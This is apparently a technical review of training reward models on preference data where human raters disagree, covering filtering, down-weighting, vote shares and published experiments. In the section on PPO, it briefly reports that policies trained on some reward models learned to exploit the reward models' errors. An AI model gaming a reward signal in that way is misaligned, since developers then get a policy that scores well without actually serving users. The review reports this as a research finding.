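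### The diffusion model's benchmark lead

Wang and colleagues report that their main model averages 66.2 across six benchmark scores. ArmoRM, which combines several attribute scores into one number, averages 62.3, and a quantile model of the kind Dorka proposed averages 64.1. They say all three models share the same data and backbone, which would mean the gain comes from the reward head.

The comparison isn't very well controlled. Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model with two published models instead of retraining the competing heads under matching conditions. The quantile model's name suggests that it builds on Llama 3.1, while the diffusion model uses a frozen Llama 3 encoder. ArmoRM combines its attributes with a learned gate, while the diffusion model takes a plain average. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench v2, one of the benchmarks in the average score, to choose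 their settings, though ArmoRM still scores higher on it, 66.5 to 65.6.

Most of the diffusion model's lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, where it scores 78.0, compared with 64.6 for ArmoRM and 61.1 for the quantile model. Without RMB, the quantile model has the highest average, at 64.7, followed by the diffusion model at 63.9 and ArmoRM at 61.9. The RMB scores also may not be comparable. RMB has a pairwise format and a best-of-N format, and Wang and colleagues label the scores in their main comparison as pairwise. For seven rival models with both figures, the "pairwise" score is 4 to 9 points above the best-of-N score, but for the diffusion model it is 14 points above. This could happen if the rivals' "pairwise" scores are actually averages of the two formats. Averaging the diffusion model's scores the same way would reduce its RMB result to 70.9 and its overall average to 65.0. The model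 whose encoder it borrows averages 64.3 with its original single-number head.

The diffusion model also ranks responses less accurately when it samples its learned distribution more faithfully. On RewardBench v2 it scores 65.6 with the default settings. Removing the guidance factor of 7, which distorts the distribution, lowers the score to 57.6. Increasing the number of denoising steps from 10 to 100, which should make the samples more exact, lowers it to 49.4. If the learned distribution were good, its mean would rank responses well under accurate sampling. Instead, the settings that might represent raters better give worse rankings, and the samples from the best-ranking settings are a poor guide to what raters think.

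None of these differences is large compared with the effect of better training data and a stronger base model. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary single-number model with 8 billion parameters, averages 76.9 on the same benchmarks.

### Policies trained on the mean reward

Developers want a better policy, and benchmark accuracy is only a proxy for that. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, used them to improve a small Llama policy, and scored the results on 500 prompts with a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b. In best-of-N selection, Bradley–Terry on majority labels, Bradley–Terry on vote shares and the plain mean–variance model performed about equally well, and the models with thresholds did better. The differences were sharper under PPO. The plain mean–variance model and Bradley–Terry on majority labels soon produced policies whose UltraRM scores fell, because the policies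 had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Predicting variance therefore did not by itself prevent this exploitation when the policy was trained on the mean. Fang and colleagues don't list Bradley–Terry on vote shares among the models that failed in this way.

Wang and colleagues ran PPO from the same starting policy with three reward models and had GPT-4.1 evaluate the results.

| Reward model used for training | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
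|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX (the encoder with its original head) | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion model, mean reward | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model leads on both benchmarks, but it beats FsfairX by only 1.2 points on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, all the policies are so weak that the scores hardly distinguish them. FsfairX was also trained on different data, so the result doesn't show that the distribution caused the gain. Both groups evaluated their policies with a single AI judge, and a policy that served dissenting users better might score no higher on such a test, or even lower.

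Models consistently detect some disagreement from the prompt and responses alone, but only modestly well, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6. No experiment here shows that predicting a distribution improves ranking by itself. Ranking accuracy rose clearly only when the model also had outside quality labels, or when the models compared differed in more than the reward head. A developer without several votes per item could reasonably use predicted disagreement to decide which items need more votes, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding which items to discard.

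## What does down-weighting a contested item do to the learned reward?

A developer who has several votes on every item can find the contested ones without a detector, but still has to decide how much they should count in training. Reducing their weight can correct or distort the learned reward, depending on how the developer records the votes, what the model learns from other items, and why the raters split. The figures below are original calculations from the loss functions, not experimental results. Published theory on statistical design and learned variances supports the general patterns.

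### Five treatments of a 3–1 vote

Three raters chose the long response, A, on the necklace item, and one chose the short response, B. The table compares five ways of training on those votes. The pull is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, so a positive pull widens the reward gap in favour of A and a negative pull narrows it.

| Treatment | Pull at a gap of 0 | Pull at 1.10 | Pull at 3 | Final gap if this is the only item |
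|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | none (it keeps growing) |
| Every vote as its own example | 1.00 | 0 | −0.81 | 1.10 |
| Vote share | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.10 |
| Majority label at half weight | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.02 | none (it keeps growing) |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |

At a gap of 0, the half-weighted majority label pulls as hard as the vote share. The same is true for any vote if the majority label has weight 2s − 1, where s is the share of raters who chose the majority option. This weight is 1 for a 4–0 vote, one half for 3–1 and zero for 2–2. A developer who weights majority labels by the margin of victory therefore starts training in the same direction as one who uses vote shares.

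The two treatments diverge as the reward gap grows. At a gap of 1.10, training on the vote share no longer widens the gap, but training on the half-weighted label still does, with a gradient of 0.125, because halving the label's weight doesn't add back the dissenting votes it leaves out.

Like training on the vote share, removing the item exerts no pull on the reward gap when the gap is 1.10. But if other items push the gap to 3, only training on the vote share pulls it back.

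For an item with four raters, entering each vote separately gives four times the pull of entering the vote share once, at every gap. If all items have four raters, this works like a higher learning rate. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rate each item, so an item with five raters would get five-thirds of the weight of an item with three, however the raters voted.

### Why a weight can change more than the speed

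In training on a single item, a weight above zero changes how fast the reward gap moves but not where it ends up, because multiplying the gradient by a positive constant doesn't change where it is zero. With small training steps, a majority label at half weight takes twice as long as one at full weight to reach any given gap, and the gap then keeps growing.

In practice, a reward model shares parameters across items. In an extreme case, the model detects only which response is longer, so it has to use the same reward gap between the longer and shorter responses for every item. Raters vote 3–1 for the longer response on 60 items and 4–0 for the shorter one on another 40, perhaps because the longer one contains errors. The model's predicted probability that the longer response is preferred settles at the weighted average of the labels.

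| Treatment of the 60 contested items | Predicted preference for the long response | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 60% | 0.41 |
| Vote share, or every vote | 45% | −0.20 |
| Majority label at half weight | 43% | −0.29 |
| Vote share at half weight | 32% | −0.75 |
| Removal | 0% | no finite gap |

The long response received 45% of the 400 votes, but majority labels make it the winner. Halving the weight of those labels on the contested items partly offsets this exaggeration and brings the prediction close to the true share, because the gap is small and the two treatments have about equal effects at small gaps. Halving the weight of the vote shares moves the prediction away from the true share, which introduces a bias into vote shares that had none.

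A model that could also recognise errors might fit both sets of items, and the weights would then matter less. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with neural networks that could fit nearly all their training labels. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, and fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases. The weights had a large effect early in training, which later faded. By the end, after a majority vote over nine runs at each weighting, 82% of the differently weighted image classifiers agreed on a typical test image, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point.

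*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) supports this with theory. If a model can separate the training data perfectly, the weights affect how fast training converges but not what it converges to. The paper conjectures that the same is true when a second model learns the weights during training.

This situation can arise in a reward model trained on majority labels if the model can rank every item as the majority did. But after the usual single pass through the data, weights still have a strong effect. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect. The effect of down-weighting a contested item therefore depends on the length of training and the amount of regularisation as well as on the weight itself. A weight of zero is an exception, because the item's label then has no influence on the model,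 however long it trains.

### A 2–2 vote favours equal rewards

An evenly split item has no majority label, but it still trains the model to give the two answers equal rewards. With a vote share of 0.5, its pull on the reward gap Δ is 0.5 − σ(Δ), which is zero only when the rewards are equal. The pull is −0.25 at a gap of 1.10 and −0.45 at a gap of 3. If the model has learned from other items to favour long answers and predicts a gap of 1.10 here, training on the 2–2 vote narrows the gap, and removing the item loses that correction.

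The correction may be wrong for that item. When 75% of people prefer A, four raters still split 2–2 about 21% of the time. Over many similar items this does no harm, because some others get 4–0 votes and the vote shares average 75%.

Dropping only the evenly split items raises the average vote share among the remaining items to 82%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.50 instead of 1.10. Fang and colleagues drop these items, so their models trained on vote shares probably learned somewhat exaggerated gaps.

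### Keeping only unanimous items

Filtering out every contested item exaggerates the gaps much more. Suppose a share p of the population prefers A, and n raters drawn independently vote on each item. All of them choose A with probability pⁿ, and all choose B with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among the items that survive the filter, the odds on A are therefore

pⁿ / (1 − p)ⁿ = (p / (1 − p))ⁿ.

Taking logarithms gives

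log-odds among kept items = n × true log-odds.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap equals the log-odds, so the filter multiplies the gap by the number of raters. The table shows the result when 75% of people prefer A.

| Raters per item | Items kept | Apparent support for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 63% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 3 | 44% | 96.4% | 3.30 |
| 4 | 32% | 98.8% | 4.39 |
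| 5 | 24% | 99.6% | 5.49 |

The kept labels accurately record real votes. The bias comes from selecting which items to keep, because a 25% minority rarely supplies all four raters on an item.

The closest published analysis is *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022), which compares training on every vote with training on majority labels. In its model, using every vote recovers the correct reward scale, while majority labels inflate it roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of raters. The paper does not study keeping only unanimous items, which inflates the scale in proportion to the number of raters. With three raters and 75% support, majority labels give a reward gap of 1.69 and the unanimity filter gives 3.30.

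### When does the ranking survive?

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and every item has the same number of independent raters, n, the filter multiplies every reward gap by n. Multiplying all the rewards by n fits the filtered data exactly, so the ranking of responses stays the same, at least with enough data, and best-of-N selection would return the same responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy depends on Δ/β, so with four raters per item, the filter has the same effect as cutting the drift penalty β to a quarter. A developer who knows about the inflation can undo it by dividing the rewards by four.

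If the number of raters varies, the inflation varies too, and dividing by a single number no longer corrects it. The filter also leaves the model little data for ranking responses of similar quality. With four raters, it keeps about 66% of items on which people favour one response by 90% to 10%, but only 12.5% of those on which opinion is evenly divided.

When raters have different tastes, the learned reward can rank responses in the wrong order. In the earlier Borda count example with three responses, a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes ranks B narrowly above A, although A has the highest average value. If four raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous results, the fitted rewards become 4.09 for A, 3.31 for B and 0 for C. A now ranks first, so the filter helps in this case.

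Down-weighting contested items can just as easily favour a minority. Suppose a model must learn a single reward gap between long and short responses, and a filter keeps only the items on which all four raters agree. Panels from one group judge three-quarters of the items, and 70% of that group prefer the long response. Panels from a second group judge the rest, and 95% of that group prefer the short one. The long response gets 54% of all votes, which gives a gap of 0.15 in its favour. But the filter keeps only 25% of the first group's items and 81% of the second's. The short response wins 54% of the kept items, so the gap becomes −0.15.

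The filter reverses the ranking by giving more influence to the group whose members agree with one another. The same would happen if the two sets of items came from different kinds of prompt that the model couldn't distinguish. Halpern and colleagues describe a single reward as a misspecified objective when preferences conflict. The choice of weights then helps determine whose preferences the reward reflects.

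### How much one vote reveals

There is also a statistical argument against discarding contested items. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. With many votes, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one vote carries

information about the gap = p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that a rater prefers A. This is highest, at 0.25, when opinion is evenly divided. To estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1, a developer needs about 400 votes if opinion is even, 533 if 75% of people prefer A, and 10,100 if 99% do.

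Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this result to choose which pairs of responses raters should compare. Their analogy is a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength.

The next table shows how much information about the gap a developer loses by compressing or filtering three votes. Each entry is the number of single votes that would carry the same information, assuming the developer corrects for the exaggeration.

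| Population that prefers A | All three votes | Majority label | Unanimous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

When 75% of raters prefer A, collecting three votes per item and keeping only the unanimous items gives less information about the size of the gap than asking one rater per item and keeping every answer. The little information that the unanimous items give comes from the rare cases in which all three raters choose B.

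Cheng and colleagues find a similar pattern for majority labels, which are nearly as efficient as individual votes when raters are almost evenly split on most items, but less so when preferences are clearer. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic dataset, models trained on majority labels were less well calibrated and made more classification errors than models trained on all the labels.

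Their theory also contains an argument for majority labels. If the assumed relation between reward and votes is wrong, adding raters to each item eventually stops improving a model trained on every vote, but continues to improve one trained on majority labels. The theory assumes that all raters share the same underlying ranking, though they can differ in how noisily they vote, so the result supports cleaning up noisy votes but doesn't apply to raters who want different things.

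An even split isn't always informative either. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing two identical alternatives yields no information, although raters forced to choose might well split evenly. In a reward model, the information from a vote depends on p(1 − p) and on how much the two responses differ in the features that the model uses. The most informative comparisons are between responses with very different features and similar rewards. A 2–2 vote between two nearly identical buyer's guides shows almost nothing, but a 2–2 vote between a buyer's guide and a one-line answer can show how people trade thoroughness against brevity.

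Experiments by Shen and colleagues support this distinction. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods that considered both the features and the closeness of the rewards did better than choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 50%. But the researchers used a published reward model instead of human raters, so the experiments don't show how well the methods work when people have opposing tastes.

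Concentrating on the most informative pairs also carries a risk. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers labels from a language model that makes systematic errors. Some of these errors may cancel out over the original mix of comparisons, but changing the mix can stop them from canceling. Filtering out contested items also changes the mix, so it could have the same effect.

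### When a contested vote deserves less weight

The argument from information depends on the votes following the Bradley–Terry model. If raters dissent only by accident, the filter's exaggeration of the reward gap corrects for their mistakes. Suppose everyone prefers A but each rater presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The vote shares then imply a gap of 2.94. Keeping only the items on which four raters agree raises it to 11.8, which better describes what people prefer.

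Contested votes also reveal less when opinions are widely spread. A mean–variance reward model takes this into account automatically. Write S for the combined standard deviation, √(σ_A² + σ_B²), and z for the gap in means divided by S. If a share s of raters prefer A, the loss pulls A's mean upwards by

pull = [s φ(z) / Φ(z) − (1 − s) φ(z) / Φ(−z)] / S,

and B's mean downwards by the same amount. Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The pull is inversely proportional to S for any given z. This is how it changes when the two means are equal:

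| Standard deviation of each response | Combined standard deviation | Pull from a 3–1 vote | Information in one vote about the gap in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

Raising both standard deviations from 1 to 3 cuts the pull to a third. The information falls to a ninth, so a developer would need nine times as many votes to estimate the gap in means with the same precision.

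The model predicts an even split in both rows, but that split is much stronger evidence that the means are close when the standard deviations are small, which means that opinions on each response vary little. If some people love a response and others hate it, a sizeable difference in means would barely change the vote.

A Bradley–Terry model assumes the same spread for every response, so it treats every even split as informative. To treat informative splits differently from other even splits, a developer needs labels for preference strength as well as vote counts.

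### Learned variances can suppress the wrong items

This automatic down-weighting is a known property of models that learn their own variance. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) describes it for networks that predict numerical values. Inputs with a high predicted variance affect the loss less, which makes the network more robust to wrong labels. The paper emphasises that this follows from the probability model rather than being added ad hoc. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) extends the idea to classification, where the ordinary loss has no such scaling.

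For numerical labels, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the prediction error divided by the predicted variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, show that this has the same effect on the mean as sampling high-variance examples less often. They consider it appropriate when the variance reflects real noise in the data. However, a network may also predict a high variance because it hasn't yet learned to fit an example, and the lower weight then makes it learn that example even more slowly. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, since the points with low predicted variance keep contributing most of the gradient.

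Down-weighting can severely damage the fit. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network to fit a sine wave with hardly any noise. Ordinary squared error produced the best possible fit of the mean within 100,000 updates, but the loss with a learned variance still gave a poor fit after ten million. On a dataset for predicting physical motion, the network gave little weight to some examples by assigning them high uncertainty, and they found that these were the most important examples to get right.

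Something similar could happen in a reward model. Suppose raters unanimously reject some long answers because they contain subtle errors, but the model has so far learned only that people like long answers. The votes conflict with its predicted means. It can reduce the loss by learning to recognise the errors or by predicting larger standard deviations for such answers. If it predicts larger standard deviations, it learns less from those items, and its high variance looks like disagreement even though the raters agreed.

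The loss does limit this escape. Large standard deviations push predictions towards 50%, which raises the loss when the means are in the right order and raters agree. On a unanimous item with a gap in means of 2, raising both standard deviations from 1 to 3 increases the loss from 0.08 to 0.38. But the sine-wave experiment had a comparable penalty on high variance, and the network still got stuck.

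To remedy this, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power β (unrelated to the drift penalty), and treat that factor as a constant during the update. At β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and at β = 1 the mean learns as it would under squared error. They found that 0.5 generally gave the best compromise. In a mean–variance reward model, multiplying each item's loss by S in the same way would cancel the division by S in the gradient for the means.

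Adding a separate penalty for contested items reduces their influence a second time, because their larger standard deviations already reduce it. In the example with standard deviations of 3, halving the item's weight would leave it with one-sixth of the influence it would have with standard deviations of 1. Comparisons alone also don't determine the scale of the standard deviations from one prompt to another, so some of this automatic weighting may have nothing to do with disagreement.

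## What happened when items that raters split on were removed, down-weighted or kept?

Real votes are messier than the ones in these calculations, and the experiments that use them answer narrower questions. In an early example, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reused the votes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which people compared two AI-written summaries of a Reddit post. They kept the comparisons that more than one person had judged. All 22 raters chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man, while raters split 11–11 over the summaries of a post about a road trip across the US.

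### Four training sets of equal size

Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set held the comparisons with the highest agreement among raters, one those with the lowest, one a spread that followed the range of agreement in the original data, and one a random sample. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 other comparisons, which were drawn at random and so included contested items.

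The set spread across agreement levels reached the highest accuracy, and reached it soonest, with the random sample close behind. The lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. The high-agreement set did well, but its more consistent votes gave it no advantage.

They also checked the rewards against expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows Kendall rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. "Consistency" means factual agreement with the article.

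| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise the spread's lead on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge. But its correlation with consistency is less than half that of the high-agreement set, and the random sample has the best average. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the spread and the random sample had similar levels of agreement. Agreement is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.34 difference between their correlations with consistency, which suggests how far two samples of 2,000 can differ by chance.

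Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summariser and scored its output with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. The set with a spread of agreement levels again gave the best scores before overfitting, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The high-agreement reward model did not improve two of the three ROUGE scores, despite its good accuracy.

Their explanation is that raters agree when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs can rely on superficial cues. They suggest generating the obvious comparisons automatically and saving human raters for the difficult ones, which filtering would tend to remove.

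A developer considering filtering would want to compare the high-agreement and random sets, since nobody proposes to train only on contested items. When the two sets were the same size, training on high-agreement items did no better than training on random ones. In practice, filtering would also leave less data to train on.

The failure of the lowest-agreement set is weaker evidence against contested items than it appears. The loss function requires a winner for every comparison, but an 11–11 vote has none, and the experiment didn't include vote shares. It also covered only summarisation, and the test items came from the same pool as the random sample, which favours training sets with a similar mix of items.

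### How the choice of test set can reverse the result

Gooding and Mansoor might have found a different ranking if they had tested only on unanimous items. Suppose that 95% of people agree on the better response for 60% of the test items, and that opinion on the rest is divided 60–40. A reward model trained on filtered data picks the more popular response on 95% of the clear items and 55% of the divisive ones, while a model trained on all the data picks it on 93% and 70%. The first model is more accurate on the clear items, but the second is more accurate on the full test set, by about 84% to 79%.

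| Test | Filtered training | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Clear items only, scored against the majority | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| All items, scored against the majority | 79.0% | 83.8% |
| All items, scored against one random vote | 74.7% | 74.8% |

Filtering does better on the first test, worse on the second and equally well on the third. The third test shows no difference because a single vote on a divisive item is nearly random. If a share m of people prefer the majority option, scoring against one randomly chosen vote multiplies any difference between two models by 2m − 1. On an item divided 60–40 this factor is 0.2, so the 15-point lead in this example becomes 3 points.

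RewardBench, with one correct answer per comparison, resembles the first test. A model that has learned nothing from contested items loses little there.

### The filters in published preference data

The people who build a dataset often decide what to do with disputed items before developers receive it. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three people rate each response, and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. They kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the samples on which even those differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. They recognised that such differences can reflect individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, and chose the threshold as a compromise. Across all stages of quality control, which included removing raters who consistently disagreed with others, they and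 their contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 at the end. Clearer guidelines contributed to this, but discarding items on which raters disagree also raises kappa, whatever the quality of the votes. If three raters voted by tossing coins, they would all agree on about a quarter of the items, and kappa on those items would be 1.

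Raters also compared the two responses directly, marking one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option for a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) number these options from −3 to 3, omitting 0. They take the three votes closest to one another and drop the item if these span more than two points, which removes 10% of items. They then average the three votes and drop the item if the average rounds to zero, which removes 22% of the remaining items. After both steps, kappa rises from 0.489 to 0.878.

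Together, the two rules ensure that the kept votes on each surviving item all favor the same response. If three votes are split between the responses, they can fall within two points of each other only if all three are "slightly better", as in −1, −1, 1. Their average then rounds to zero, which excludes the item.

With three raters, this is the unanimity filter of the previous section. With five, it works very differently. At least three of five raters must be on the same side, and one side of the scale spans only two points, so the first rule can never drop an item with five usable votes. Suppose opinion is polarised and every rater calls one response "much better":

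| Votes (A–B) | Three closest votes | What enters the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | span six points | nothing |
| 3–2 | all for A | "A is much better" |

A 3–2 vote is at least as contested as a 2–1 vote, but it counts as a strong consensus under the rules. If 75% of people prefer A and everyone feels strongly, the learned reward gap would be 3.30 with three raters per item and 2.16 with five, while the correct gap is 1.10. HelpSteer2 added raters to samples on which the first three had differed widely, so the items with five votes are likely to be among the more divisive ones.

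Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also keep the three closest votes in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the larger successor dataset, and drop items on which these votes span more than two points. In their view, a wide span means that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. They also drop any item that a rater marked as having no valid response. They release items whose votes average to zero but don't train their reward models on them.

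The case for these filters rests mainly on agreement between raters. Wang, Dong and colleagues write that such agreement proved crucial for training in their early explorations. But higher agreement after filtering doesn't show that the reward model is better. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the dropped items. The main benchmark comparisons in *HelpSteer2* and *HelpSteer2-Preference* are instead between datasets, base models and loss functions.

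### Weighting by strength of preference

One of those loss functions is a form of down-weighting. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiply the Bradley–Terry loss for each item by the strength of its average preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", so a slight preference has a third of the influence of a strong one. They compare this with the ordinary loss and with a margin loss, which requires a larger reward gap when the preference is stronger. All the models are versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored on RewardBench.

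| Starting point | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Loss weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model already trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength raises the score in both cases, by 1.2 points in one and 1.0 in the other. These are small gains on a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons.

However, the weights measure strength of preference rather than disagreement. The filter had already removed every item with a visible dissent, so a weight of 1 means the remaining raters all had a mild preference. A polarised 3–2 vote that survived the filter gets a weight of 3. The result supports learning less from near-ties when the model is tested on comparisons with clear answers. It doesn't show the effect of halving the weight of a 3–1 vote.

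### Dropping one rater's near-ties

DeepMind researchers tested a filter on near-ties in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted statements that the group might agree on, and each person rated six drafts on a seven-point scale.

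Bakker and colleagues turned each person's six ratings into 15 pairs and trained a reward model to predict which statement in a pair that person would prefer. They dropped every pair whose ratings were within one point of each other. Training was faster and the model was better than when they dropped only exact ties. The improvement held on an evaluation set with only exact ties removed, so it didn't come from making the test easier.

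The filter removes a pair of statements only when a single participant is indifferent between them, so disagreement between participants stays in the training data. If one participant rates statement A 7 and statement B 2, and another rates A 2 and B 7, both pairs are kept with opposite labels. The labels don't conflict, because the reward model's input also includes each participant's written opinion, which would be hidden in an ordinary dataset.

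Bakker and colleagues also screened out unreliable participants. They had everyone rate every statement twice and excluded participants whose two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa below 0.6, which left 67% of the participants in the training data. Ghafouri and colleagues later recommended a similar approach. This screening requires repeated ratings from the same person, which MultiPref and HelpSteer2 don't have.

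A vote count separates near-ties from conflicts of taste less cleanly. The items that HelpSteer2-Preference drops because their ratings average to zero are 2–1 splits among people with slight preferences, and many may be near-ties of the kind that Bakker and colleagues found unhelpful. The items it drops because their ratings span a wide range are more likely to reflect strong opposing views or a serious mistake.

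### Filtering against soft labels in text classification

Text classification researchers compared removing disputed items with using soft labels long before reward models became common. In *Noise or additional information?*, Jamison and Gurevych (2015) studied five tasks in which most items had five or ten crowdsourced labels. They trained classifiers on all items with their combined labels, on only the items above a moderate or strict level of agreement, and on soft labels, which included each of an item's labels in proportion to its share of the votes.

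They kept every test item. The table gives scores on the full test set, with scores on the hard items, those with low rater agreement, in brackets. The scores for political bias and sadness are correlations with the average rating, and those for the other tasks are F1, a measure of correct classification.

| Task | All items, combined label | Moderate filter | Strict filter | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
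| Political bias in blogs | 0.236 (0.144) | 0.231 (0.210) | 0.140 (0.010) | 0.223 (0.131) |
| Correct word stems | 0.797 (0.568) | 0.796 (0.569) | – | 0.766 (0.539) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.513 (0.330) | 0.543 (0.361) | 0.499 (0.304) | 0.499 (0.304) |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 (0.370) | 0.810 (0.382) | 0.771 (0.310) | 0.789 (0.353) |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.446 (0.115) | 0.453 (0.265) | 0.326 (0.059) | 0.450 (0.112) |

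Moderate filtering improved results by a statistically significant margin on four of the five tasks, either overall or on hard items. Soft labels did not consistently help. Jamison and Gurevych conclude that removing items with low agreement is the best strategy.

This is the strongest result in favour of filtering, and it doesn't depend on a filtered test set. The filter helped most on the contested test items. That would make sense if much of the dissent was error, which is plausible for tasks like labelling parts of speech, where an expert could identify the right answer.

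Several features limit what Jamison and Gurevych's study implies for reward models. Where they had a choice of cut-offs, they picked the one that did best on hard items in separate development data, which favours the filter on those items. The datasets are small, and the sadness task has only 100 headlines, 20 of them hard. The sentence task is a yes-or-no question, and its baseline score of 0.513 is barely better than guessing. The strict filter did worse than no filter on every task where they tried it, because it left too little data. On political bias, the moderate filter removed only about 15% of the sentences.

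The soft labels also worked differently from vote shares in a Bradley–Terry model. For two of the tasks the classifier was a support vector machine, whose penalty falls linearly until an example is clearly on the right side. If a share s of the votes supports the majority label, the conflicting copies of the item push its score towards that label with a net force of 2s − 1, until the score is as decisive as a unanimous item's. In these two tasks, soft labels therefore amount to majority labels weighted by the margin of victory, so Jamison and Gurevych were in effect comparing removal with down-weighting.

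On word stems, this down-weighting did worse than either removing the items raters agreed on least or keeping them at full weight. The order was the same on the sentence task, but the three soft-label scores there are identical to the strict filter's, which may be a copying error.

### Keeping contested items as vote shares

Neural networks trained with a logarithmic loss can learn vote shares correctly. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct training target and not a noisy estimate of one true answer. They trained small classifiers on frozen text or image models, using either majority labels or the full distribution, and ran each setup with ten random seeds.

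| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of text | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels improved accuracy on one dataset and made no clear difference on the other two. On all three, they brought the predictions closer to the annotators' distribution. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but their figures imply 13%, 16% and 32%, which average to 20%. Some reduction was to be expected, because the soft-label loss minimises this quantity. The soft-label models' uncertainty also tracked human disagreement better, which is more informative. On the sentence dataset,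 the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

The test sets kept contested items. The image dataset has more of them than an ordinary sample would, because Singh and colleagues sampled it evenly across levels of disagreement, and this gives soft labels more opportunity to help.

Their argument is also easier to accept with 100 annotators than with four. If 75% of people would choose a label, the share who choose it in a sample has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 annotators and 22 points with four.

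### A cost on unanimous items

An average over all items can hide opposite effects on different kinds of item. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and were unanimous on 66% of them. The researchers trained two language models on majority labels and on vote shares, for each dialect separately and for all three together. They tested the models on whole samples, including contested comments.

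Soft labels made no clear difference to how well the models predicted the majority verdict. They brought the predicted shares closer to the annotators' shares on contested comments in seven of the eight combinations of model and setting, but moved the predicted shares further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight.

A small calculation shows how one change can do both. Bazaid and Zubiaga measure the distance as twice the difference between the predicted and the observed share. Suppose soft labels lower a prediction from 95% to 80%:

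| Annotators who call the comment sexist | Distance at 95% | Distance at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 0.57 | 0.27 |
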